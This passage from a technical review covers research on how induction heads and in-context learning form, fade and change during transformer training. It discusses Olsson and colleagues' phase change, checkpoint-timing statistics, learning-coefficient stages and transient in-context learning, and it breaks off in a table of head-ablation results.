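Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers, and some had only attention layers. The full-scale models had up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured in-context learning by subtracting the average loss at the 500th token of a text from the average loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly early in training, from below 0.15 to about 0.4. A score of 0.4 means that a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

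Three other things happened in the same window, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens:

- Induction heads formed.
- The loss fell more steeply than just before or just after, which made a visible bump in the curve.
- The models' predictions began to change in a different way. The researchers recorded the loss on 10,000 separate tokens at each checkpoint and plotted the two directions in which these losses varied most. Each model's path across the plot turned sharply.

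One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes. The loss is an average over all the text, so a new skill that lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand lowers the average by only 0.002. A visible bump must come from a change that affects much more of the text.

### Moving the transition

Olsson and colleagues also tried to shift the transition by changing the architecture. An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer to record the previous token. In their "smeared key" models, every key is instead a mixture of the key at its own position and the key at the position before:

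new kⱼ = σkⱼ + (1 − σ)kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of σ between 0 and 1. One layer is now enough to form an induction head. If in-context learning depends on such heads, one-layer models should now acquire it and two-layer models should acquire it sooner, and both of these happened.

This is better evidence than the original match in timing, because the researchers caused the shift and in-context learning shifted along with the heads. But smeared keys also help with any other computation that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the change was not specific to induction heads. The researchers concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

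Their ablations covered the small models throughout training. In those with only attention layers, induction heads played the dominant role from the start of the transition to the end of training. One puzzling result was that a six-layer model developed a head late in training that was not an induction head, yet removing it had much the same effect as reversing the transition. Ablations are harder to interpret in models that also have fully connected layers, because these layers and the attention heads may produce an ability together. Ablating one head can also understate its importance if other heads do similar jobs.

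Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with fully connected layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Overall | Strong | Medium | Medium |

For large models, the overall grade of the evidence depends mostly on timing and on the similarity to small models. The researchers also found that some heads in their largest model could do more than copy repeated random tokens. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, one of these heads attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word of the translation.

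### From timing to cause

In many models, induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same short window. Two unrelated changes would be unlikely to coincide so often, so they are probably connected. The simplest explanation is that the heads produce in-context learning. This last inference is the weakest, because a common cause would give the same observations.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that such a cause might be the model learning, during this window, to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. The one-layer smeared-key models went through the transition without a second attention layer, which counts against the strongest version of this idea. In a large model, though, other combinations of heads could still form at the same time and account for much of the improvement.

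The training schedule could also have caused both changes. The small models went through the transition at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than the general window. Their learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so this warm-up ended within that range. The researchers did not think the schedule triggered the transition, and the smeared-key models support this view, because changing the architecture was enough to shift the transition. But the warm-up could still have influenced when the circuit formed and the loss dropped.

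The effect of model size also changed in the window. Before it, the loss fell faster in large models than in small ones, and afterwards it fell faster in small ones. Induction heads might explain this reversal, but the timing also fits a separate cause.

The spacing of the checkpoints also matters. Suppose a researcher has ten checkpoints, and therefore nine intervals, and two unrelated changes each fall into one of the intervals at random. Whichever interval contains one change, the other has a 1 in 9 chance of landing in it too. Structures often form early, which makes matches more likely. If each change has a 50% chance of falling in the first interval and an equal chance of falling in each of the other eight, they share an interval with probability

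0.5² + 8 × 0.0625² ≈ 0.28

The small models had 200 checkpoints, about one every 50 million tokens, which is enough to follow the transition closely. The full-scale models had only 14 or 15, with the number of steps doubling from one to the next. Those with up to 16 layers had checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the window. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of syntactic attention, likewise notes that several abilities may have seemed to appear together because the later checkpoints were further apart.

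Seeing the two changes coincide in many models is weaker evidence of a link than it might seem, because models with the same training data saw the same examples in the same order. If the data or the schedule separately fixed when the circuit forms and when the loss drops, the same chance coincidence could appear in every model.

Researchers can also create a match by choosing what to measure after seeing the results. If a change is equally likely to fall in any of nine intervals, there is a 69% chance that at least one of ten unrelated measures will change in the same interval as the circuit. Olsson and colleagues reduced this risk by trying token positions other than 50 and 500, and their conclusions stayed the same. But they defined the window from the rise in the in-context learning score, so the window is not separate evidence that the score rose abruptly.

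The mechanism could also change after the window while the score stays constant. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, and a model may need new mechanisms to keep the loss at the 500th token lower by the same amount. Olsson and colleagues were therefore more confident in their claim for the transition than for the end of training. Two years later, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) still called the match in timing an "interesting coincidence" and said that relatively little was known about how induction heads emerge.

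### The same transition without attention

A network that cannot form induction heads can still show a sharp improvement in in-context learning, so the improvement is not a reliable sign of them. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. Each of their artificial sequences contained filler words and repeated mentions of either Mr Dursley or Mr Wonka, but never both. The best prediction for the first name is 50% for each, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Every later name in the sequence can be predicted with certainty.

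The researchers trained a small two-layer transformer and a recurrent network on this task. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a short list of numbers forward as its memory. It has no attention heads, so it must have solved the task in some other way. Its training curve differed somewhat from the transformer's, but both showed a sharp transition. After training, the two networks had almost the same loss at every position in the sequence.

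The shape of a loss curve therefore doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. The result is weaker evidence about whether induction heads caused the transition in language models, because different networks can acquire the same ability in different ways. The task is also much easier than copying arbitrary text. The recurrent network only had to remember which of two names it had seen, and a transformer could do the task with one head that attends to any earlier name, without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues observed the induction heads directly in the language models.

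Riechers and colleagues also gave a general reason to expect in-context learning in any architecture. If the statistics of the data do not depend on position, the average uncertainty about the next token cannot rise as the context gets longer:

H(next token | longer context) ≤ H(next token | shorter context)

A network that comes close to the lowest possible loss must follow this pattern, whatever its internal structure. So in-context learning in a well-trained model is weak evidence for any particular circuit. The inequality does not predict when in training the ability will appear or whether it will appear suddenly.

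### Sudden gains under a smooth loss

A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. Suppose a text contains ten kinds of token in equal numbers. The network learns them one after another, and each kind's loss falls from 1 to 0 over 100 steps. The average loss then falls steadily for 1,000 steps, although the network learned each kind quickly. A researcher who looked for circuits only near sudden drops in the average loss would miss the circuits for all ten kinds.

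Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes without deciding in advance which skills to test. Separating the loss by token is not always enough, because predicting one token may require several skills that the network learns at different times. They therefore separated it by direction in weight space as well:

1. At intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss surface curves most, leaving out directions already found. Call each direction b.
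2. For each token x, estimate how much the weights' movement along b changed the loss on x. The main term is the slope of that token's loss along b multiplied by the distance moved, or ⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ × ⟨b, θ(t+1) − θ(t)⟩. A smaller term corrects for curvature.
3. Add up these changes over time, which gives a separate curve for each token and direction.
4. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

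They tested the method on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 158 + 267, the units digits add up to 15, so the network has to carry 1 into the tens column. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated only the digit positions, while grouping them by direction also separated the cases with a carry.

| Curves used to group the tokens | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000 |
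|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss changes due to single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss changes along the chosen directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The average loss had levelled off by step 1,000, so the last column counts changes that the average would not have revealed. However, each breakthrough is dated by the point where its curve accelerates most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the 35.5% doesn't measure how sudden the changes were. The middle column reports only each method's best group, which gives an advantage to methods that produce more groups. The plotted curves for carries show clear drops, which are better evidence of sudden learning than either percentage.

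In a second test, the researchers trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 directions, 22 of which had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description, such as the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. They refined these descriptions by hand after looking at examples, so the link between each group and a skill is less certain than it is for carrying. The method also needs very frequent measurements, taken every 20 steps in the addition experiment, which may be impractical for a large model.

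Carrying probably needs its own circuit, but the method identifies only a group of tokens and a direction in weight space. To find the parts of the network that do the carrying, researchers would still have to analyse the network before and after the change.

### Following circuits and features through training

Other researchers start with a known circuit and look for it at every checkpoint. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one of their four tasks, the model had to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another asked for the year a war ended, given the year it began.

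For each task and checkpoint, the researchers used an automatic method to score the connections between a model's components. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the signals on all other connections with signals from a misleading input. They also measured how strongly the heads in each circuit behaved like known types, including induction heads and name movers (which copy the correct name to the output).

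Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and immediately afterward became able to choose a later year. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models improved at the name task. The order was similar in models of very different sizes, but those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the name task more slowly than some smaller ones.

Tigges and colleagues concluded that they could be "reasonably sure" these heads were responsible for the new abilities. Their evidence is stronger than timing alone, because they tested which components each model used. But Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart for most of training, so only three fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens. This spacing is often too wide to show whether a head or an ability came first. The Pythia models also saw the same data in the same order, so the similar timing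 across models may partly reflect the data.

Individual heads later weakened or changed function while performance stayed the same. In the circuit for the name task, other heads took over and the overall algorithm remained. An explanation of how that algorithm formed therefore need not explain which heads carry it out at the end of training.

Features are directions in a model's activity that correspond to recognisable patterns. They are harder to follow because a feature's direction can change between checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* by training one crosscoder on 32 Pythia checkpoints at once. A crosscoder describes a model's activity on each token as a sum of a few features. Each feature has one activation per token, shared by all the checkpoints, and a separate direction for each checkpoint. If a feature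 does not exist yet at a checkpoint, training the crosscoder shrinks its direction there almost to zero, so the length of the direction at each checkpoint shows when the feature forms.

Most of the features that formed during training began forming around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Feature directions before that step were nearly perpendicular to those after it. Although many features began forming at about the same time, some formed abruptly and others gradually. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, which limits how precisely anyone can date this turning point.

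In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that recorded the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for induction appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens), much later than the induction heads that Tigges and colleagues found in smaller models of the same family. The two results use different measures, since induction heads are identified by where they attend, while the features are patterns of activity in a single middle layer. Anyone claiming that induction formed at the same time as some ability therefore has to specify which measure of induction they used.

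### Stages from the shape of the loss surface

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided training into stages without using any measure of heads or abilities. They estimated the local learning coefficient, λ, which depends on how much the weights can vary near a solution without raising the loss. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, ignoring logarithmic factors,

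V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For example, if the loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only a², b can vary freely, so the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. The earlier two-weight network also has λ = ½ at its solutions, because the weights can move along the curve ab = 1 without changing the loss. A lower λ means the network has more of this freedom, which researchers call degeneracy.

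The idea that λ should mark stages comes from a theory of Bayesian learning. For n training examples, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and another has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 20. The theory favours the first solution up to about 14,400 examples and the second one after that, and the switch can be sudden. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, however, and Hoogland and colleagues use the comparison only as an analogy.

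They trained a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they let the weights wander randomly nearby and estimated λ from how much the loss rose. They divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage and longer common phrases in the second. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when in-context learning also improved. Training from other random starting weights gave similar divisions.

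The boundaries did not depend on the heads, so the researchers could not have placed them to fit the circuit. But they looked for changes in structure and behaviour after dividing training into stages, so some matches could still be accidental. They also estimated λ throughout training, although the theory defines it only at minima. The results again show only that several things changed together. The researchers call this preliminary evidence of a link, although the paper's title uses the causal word "drives".

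In the derivation by Muşat and colleagues, the head that looks for a match developed before the previous-token head. The studies of features and of stages found the reverse order in language models. This may be because knowing the previous token helps a model predict natural text even without an induction head. For example, a model can predict "America" more confidently after "States of" than after "of" alone. The items in Muşat and colleagues' task were random, so knowing the previous token did not help in this way. If this explanation is right, training on text without predictable phrases should delay the previous-token head.

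### Turning a coincidence into evidence

More frequent checkpoints would show whether the induction heads or the improvement in in-context learning came first. If in-context learning improved before any induction head had formed, the heads could not have produced that part of the improvement. To avoid saving thousands of checkpoints, researchers can use one run to locate the transition, then repeat it with the same starting weights and data, saving a checkpoint every few steps around that point. The closer spacing makes it less likely that the two changes coincide only by chance, but it cannot rule out a common cause of both.

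Running the same training with many random seeds would show whether in-context learning also appears earlier or later when the head does. Some runs may learn everything faster, so researchers should also track an ability that does not depend on the head, such as matching a verb to its subject. If the timing of in-context learning follows the head more closely than it follows verb agreement, general learning speed is a poor explanation for the link. A single run may also not be typical because, according to Biderman and colleagues, random variation near the point where an ability emerges can divide runs into clusters that generalise in different ways.

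A prediction made before training is less likely to come true by chance. Muşat and colleagues' N² rule for how long an induction head takes to form is one such prediction. If a theory predicts the correct one of nine intervals in each of five independent experiments, the probability of matching that by random guessing is 1 in 59,049. But as Biderman and colleagues point out, a curve fitted to earlier runs can also predict well without explaining anything. The prediction should therefore follow from the proposed mechanism and fail if that mechanism is wrong.

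To test the causal claim directly, researchers have to change when the head forms while altering as little else as possible. They could block the attention pattern of induction heads until well after the usual transition, then allow it. In-context learning should then be delayed too, unless something other than the heads produces it. The blocking could also cause a delay by slowing all learning, so a control run should block a different attention pattern to the same extent. Researchers should also check whether the model acquires the same ability in another way without induction heads, as the recurrent network suggests it might.

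## Circuits that form and later disappear

Researchers call a circuit transient if it forms during training and later disappears. Its attention heads may stop showing the pattern that identified them, or the model may lose the ability they supported. Either can happen while the training loss keeps falling. Researchers comparing an early checkpoint with a late one need to distinguish three cases.

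| Case | The ability, late in training | The original heads, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The function vanishes | Gone | Changed, or put to another use |
| The function moves to other heads | Still there | Removing them makes little difference |
| The structure stays but is no longer used | Gone, or produced in another way | They behave as before, but removing them makes little difference |

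Someone who studied only the final model would miss the first two cases. In the third, they would find a clear structure and might wrongly assume that the model uses it.

### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task with two possible solutions. Each sequence contained eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth picture whose label the model had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could find them and copy their label (in-context learning). Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead store the labels in its weights and use those (in-weights learning).

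The researchers used two tests to tell these methods apart. In one, they labelled two characters 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so stored labels were useless and random guessing was right half the time. In the other, none of the eight pictures showed the character to be labelled, so only stored labels could help.

A 12-layer model became good at the in-context test, then got steadily worse at it while its training loss continued to fall. Its accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. Most runs lasted 50 million steps. Chan and colleagues had used the same settings a year earlier but stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so they did not see it fade.

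The model already labelled its training sequences correctly, but the loss also depends on the probability it gives the right label. Raising that probability from 99% to 99.9% cuts the loss from about 0.010 to 0.001, so even a small advantage can keep changing the weights. Singh and colleagues suggested that in-weights learning has such an advantage because attention is never perfectly selective. A head that copies a label from the context also copies a little information from the other pictures.

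They then varied the data and the model:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More pictures of each character (from 10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Some characters far more common than others | Never appeared |
| More layers | No consistent effect |
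| More numbers in the list at each position | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Moderate L2 regularization | No decline during the run |

The number of characters affected in-context learning more than the number of pictures did. When two datasets each had 256,000 pictures, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters than with 1,600, perhaps because each character came up less often and its label was harder to store.

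L2 regularization adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. At moderate strengths, in-context learning lasted and in-weights learning faded instead, which suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than in-weights learning does. At higher strengths, in-context learning became transient again, and in-weights learning never developed.

None of these models was a language model, but the effect also appeared when the researchers replaced the pictures with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models, sorted into 3,200 groups of five. Natural text has a very large vocabulary and very uneven word frequencies, and both properties delayed the decline in these experiments. Singh and colleagues thought this might be why nobody had yet reported the same loss in large language models.

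### Separate mechanisms in competition

Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning and in-weights learning compete for space in the residual stream, the vectors that a transformer's layers share. Widening these vectors slowed the decline of in-context learning. When the researchers trained models on data that allowed only one method, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. Reduced competition therefore probably explains the slower decline.

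In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) showed that two mechanisms can compete even when they occupy separate parts of a network. Their task used K random items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. The context contained N item-label pairs, and the model had to label an exact copy of one of those items. In their simplified model, an attention head learns to copy the label from the context, while fully connected layers learn to store the labels. The prediction depends on the sum of the two outputs.

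Two numbers describe the head. β measures how sharply it attends to the matching item, and w measures how strongly it copies that item's label. Early in training they follow approximately

dβ/dt = (c/N) w e^β

dw/dt = (c/N) e^β

Here c is the average probability that the fully connected layers alone assign to the wrong label. It starts at about ½ and falls as they store more labels. Since both equations contain c, each stored label slows the head's growth, and if the fully connected layers finish storing the labels first, the head never forms.

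The outcome therefore depends on which mechanism learns faster. The head takes time proportional to N to learn, while the time to store the labels grew roughly as K^0.7 in separate experiments. In-context learning should therefore be learned first when K is above a threshold proportional to N^1.43. In trained one-layer transformers, Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41. With 100 pairs in the context, the threshold was about 10,000 items. Near it, runs with different random seeds ended up with one method or the other, but rarely a mixture. The fully connected layers could store far more than 10,000 labels, so a lack of capacity did not cause the switch to in-context learning.

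Once the head works, little loss remains, so the fully connected layers learn much more slowly. If there is an L2 penalty on w, their slow progress eventually weakens the head. The penalty pulls w down and the remaining loss pulls it up, and the two balance when

w e^w = m/λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The number m is about 1 when the fully connected layers know nothing and approaches zero as they store the labels. For λ = 0.001, the formula gives:

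| m | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

Without the penalty, w keeps growing and in-context learning never fades. In Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, in-context learning faded only when they regularized the attention head more heavily than the fully connected layers.

Nguyen and Reddy's explanation agrees with only some of the 2023 results. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning still faded when they applied weight decay only to the attention layers, and faded less when they applied it only to the fully connected layers. But in-context learning also faded in their models without any regularization, which Nguyen and Reddy's explanation does not allow.

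### A lasting strategy that shares parts with the transient one

Competition can explain why in-context learning fades, but not why it appears in a model that later relies on a different strategy. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced this rise and fall in a transformer small enough to analyze in detail. It had two attention layers with eight heads each and no fully connected layers. Each sequence contained two labelled pictures and a third to label, drawn from a set of 12,800 characters.

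The strategy that replaced in-context learning used both the weights and the context. The model stored each character's label in its weights, then found that label in the context and copied it. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). Suppose character X always had the label 24 during training and character Y always had 25. The researchers swapped the two labels in the context and then showed X again. Early in training the model answered 25, as the context implied, but by the end it answered 24. It almost never answered 24, however, if that label was missing from the context. Between about 3 and 20 million training sequences, the model could use both in-context learning and CIWL.

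Both of them use the same second layer:

| Strategy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Each label attends to the picture before it. | The query attends to the right label and copies it. |
| CIWL | Each label attends to itself. | The query attends to the right label and copies it. |

To confirm this, the researchers combined weights from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved as they originally had, except at the very start of training. When they instead froze the first layer at some checkpoint, the model's behaviour stopped changing. The transition therefore happened in the first layer. The induction heads remained in the second layer even after the model stopped learning from the context.

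Ablation showed that the final model still needed both layers. On a test of CIWL where chance is 50%, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when the researchers removed the first layer's effect on the second layer's keys, and to 59.3% when they removed its effect on the values. But a one-layer transformer can also learn CIWL, so the task itself does not require two layers.

The shared layer also seems to help in-context learning form. When the researchers trained a model on data with random labels, where only in-context learning could work, it stayed on a plateau for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a model that had finished learning CIWL. To check whether that layer helped only because its model had once learned in context, they repeated the experiment with second layers from models whose training had never allowed in-context learning. Layers taken after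 about 10 to 32 million training sequences still worked, but earlier and later ones did not.

Two other experiments ruled out simpler explanations. In the first, the researchers prevented in-context learning by stopping first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. CIWL developed almost as usual, so in-context learning is not a necessary step towards it. The second tested whether the random starting weights happened to contain a nearly finished in-context circuit. The researchers retrained the model from the same starting weights with the three first-layer heads that mattered most for in-context learning switched off. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later, using other heads.

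Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this, with two competing mechanisms that share parts. One mechanism learns faster, and the other reaches a slightly lower loss. The faster one appears first and then disappears, unless the final losses are set equal. In the real task, in-context learning might have the higher final loss because it has to match two different pictures of the same character. They therefore put an exact copy of the query picture into the context. In-context learning then persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. This result is strong evidence for the explanation because they derived the prediction before running the experiment.

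However, in-context learning faded and later came back in slightly larger models with added fully connected layers, trained on only five pictures per character. A decline during a training run of limited length therefore does not show how the model would eventually behave if training continued.

### A changing balance between loss and complexity

Another group of explanations ignores the heads and compares the two solutions as wholes. They build on the Bayesian rule that Hoogland and colleagues drew on, which for n examples favours the solution with the lowest nL + λ ln n. Here the local learning coefficient λ serves as the measure of complexity. Suppose the complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the simple one, and its λ is 50 higher. The complex solution becomes preferable when

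0.01n > 50 ln n

which happens near n = 54,500. At 10,000 examples, the complex solution gains 100 from its lower loss but pays about 461 for its complexity. At 100,000 examples it gains 1,000 and pays about 576.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland et al., 2025) uses this argument to explain a similar transition in a regression task. Each sequence contained noisy examples of one linear rule from a fixed set of M. A model could solve the task with ridge regression, which works for any rule and fits it to the examples while keeping the coefficients small. It could instead memorise the M rules and average those that best fit the examples, which gives a lower loss on the training rules but fails on new ones.

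| Number of rules M | What the transformer did |
|---|---|
| Very few | Went straight to the memorised rules |
| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge regression, then moved to the memorised rules |
| 182 and 256 | Ended between the two |
| 362 or more | Approached ridge regression and stayed there |

With more rules, memorising them gives less of an advantage and takes a more complex model. Both changes delay the switch:

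| Advantage in loss | Extra λ | Switch near n = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 54,500 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 117,000 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 248,000 |

Carroll and colleagues checked both trends. The difference in loss shrank as M increased. The estimated λ of models that had memorised their rules rose with M, and passed that of ridge regression at about the value of M where the transient phase began. The theory did not predict that this estimate would stop rising above 32 rules, as it did, possibly because these models had not memorised their rules completely.

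### What the Bayesian argument assumes about gradient descent

Bayesian learning compares all possible weight settings at once, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single setting step by step. Applying the formula to training therefore assumes that gradient descent moves between solutions in the same order as training steps increase that Bayesian learning does as examples increase. Carroll and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They describe the comparison between the two processes as qualitative and say that the principle behind gradient descent is still unknown.

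The formula also treats each solution as a minimum of the loss. If ridge regression were a minimum for the transformer, gradient flow would never leave it. There must therefore be a downhill path, perhaps a very gentle one, from ridge regression to the other solution, and the formula does not describe that path.

The formula also predicts a very abrupt switch, whereas in-context learning faded gradually in the 2023 experiments. In the example above, the predicted odds are about 126 to 1 for the simple solution at 54,000 examples and about 70 to 1 for the complex one at 55,000. The formula predicts that the memorised solution should always be favoured in the end, but the transformers with 362 or more rules never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as possible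 reasons.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, changed the formula to fit neural networks better. They treated a model's prediction as a weighted average of a memorising solution and a generalising one, with

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorising solution's advantage in loss, and ΔK is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. The exponent 1 − α comes from the observation that a network's loss usually falls as a power of the amount of training. With this exponent, each step counts for less than the one before, so the switch is more gradual.

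The researchers fitted three numbers to the outputs of some of their transformers and used them to predict the others. This worked very well in three different tasks. In linear regression, for example, the formula explained 97% of the variation on average. It also predicts when generalisation should give way to memorisation:

N = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make generalisation last four times as long. The measured times did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two were off the predicted curve. As the number of tasks grows, ΔL approaches zero and the predicted time approaches infinity. This could explain why Carroll and colleagues' transformers with many rules never stopped using ridge regression.

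This close fit shows that loss and complexity are enough to predict which solution a model's behavior will resemble. But Wurgaft and colleagues assumed a preference for simple solutions rather than deriving it from gradient descent. They also did not examine the weights, so their formula would be equally accurate whether the two solutions used the same attention heads or entirely different ones.

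*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve two competing solutions. The memorising solution can be written as a sum of terms, from simple to complex, and the simple terms alone are close to the generalising solution. A model that learns the simple terms first would therefore generalise before it memorises. Similarly, the linear network in the earlier example treats a canary and a salmon alike before it learns to separate them. On this view, a model can stop generalising by adding terms, without losing any mechanism.

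### Where the explanations disagree

Four results help to separate the three main explanations:

| Result | Separate mechanisms | Shared parts | Loss against complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning fades without regularization | Conflicts | Fits, if copying has a higher final loss | Fits, if copying has a higher final loss |
| It persists when the context contains an exact copy | Fits | Predicted in advance | Fits, because the difference in loss shrinks |
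| It forms slowly when it is the only useful strategy | Conflicts | Fits | No prediction |
| More tasks delay the fading disproportionately | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Predicted in advance |

The first conflict may come from the choice of task. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the context always contains an exact copy of the item to be labelled. Singh and colleagues later made in-context learning persist under this same condition. If the context instead contained a different picture of the same character, copying would never be perfect, and stored labels could replace in-context learning even without a penalty on the head. Training Nguyen and Reddy's model on inexact copies, without regularization, would test this.

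The second conflict, over whether the mechanisms are independent, is more fundamental. If they were, in-context learning should form fastest when nothing else can reduce the loss, but in the two-layer transformer it formed much more slowly under that condition. Nguyen and Reddy's model also starts on a plateau, but storing labels can only make that plateau longer. Each item in their task comes joined to its label, so one attention layer is enough for copying, and the two mechanisms have no second layer to share. The mechanisms may therefore be roughly independent in one-layer models but not in circuits that span several layers.

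The loss-complexity explanation is compatible with either of the others because it addresses which solution the model uses after a given amount of training, not how the model gets from one solution to the other. The experiments on shared parts address that transition, and only they can explain why the finished model's second layer contains induction heads.

### Induction heads that come and go in language models

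In language models, the ability to continue a repeated sequence usually persists, but the attention heads responsible for it can change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) follows individual heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its fully connected parts for each token. Xu reports that OLMo and OLMoE were both trained on DCLM, a collection of web text, and Pythia on the Pile, an older collection. The paper describes ten checkpoints per model but lists nine each for Pythia and OLMo and eight for OLMoE.

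Xu tested every head at every checkpoint on random tokens that contained a pair A B and, later, a second A. A head counted as part of the induction circuit if its attention to B was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions. Xu also counted attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. The table shows when each model first reached three milestones, in billions of training tokens.

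| Milestone | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

Xu concluded that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than attention sinks in the two DCLM models, measured in tokens (11.5 times for OLMo and 21 for OLMoE). These ratios depend on using the 50% milestone for sinks, because OLMoE reached the 10% milestone at only twice the number of tokens it needed for induction heads. But OLMoE's induction heads were already present at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so they may have formed much earlier. In Pythia, induction heads and the first sinks appeared between the same two checkpoints, so their order is unknown.

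The sinks' share of heads also grew differently across the models, jumping from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo but rising gradually in the other two. None of the models had sinks in its first two layers at any checkpoint. These differences make it unlikely that induction heads and sinks result from a single transition.

The first induction circuit in each model overlapped only partly with the final one. The number of heads in both circuits, divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. OLMo kept its one early induction head and added two more. In OLMoE, the induction pattern in the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1, and other heads took their place. The turnover does not depend on the chosen threshold of 50, since thresholds between 30 and 100 gave overlaps of 0.2 to 0.5. Heads that became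 sinks, by contrast, remained sinks.

### Whether the retired heads still matter

A head that no longer shows the induction pattern may still contribute to induction. Xu tested this by removing heads and measuring the change, in percentage points, in how often the model predicted B.

| Heads removed | When the circuit first formed | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three early heads that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
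| OLMoE: all the early heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one of these, which became a sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: another, which became a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |

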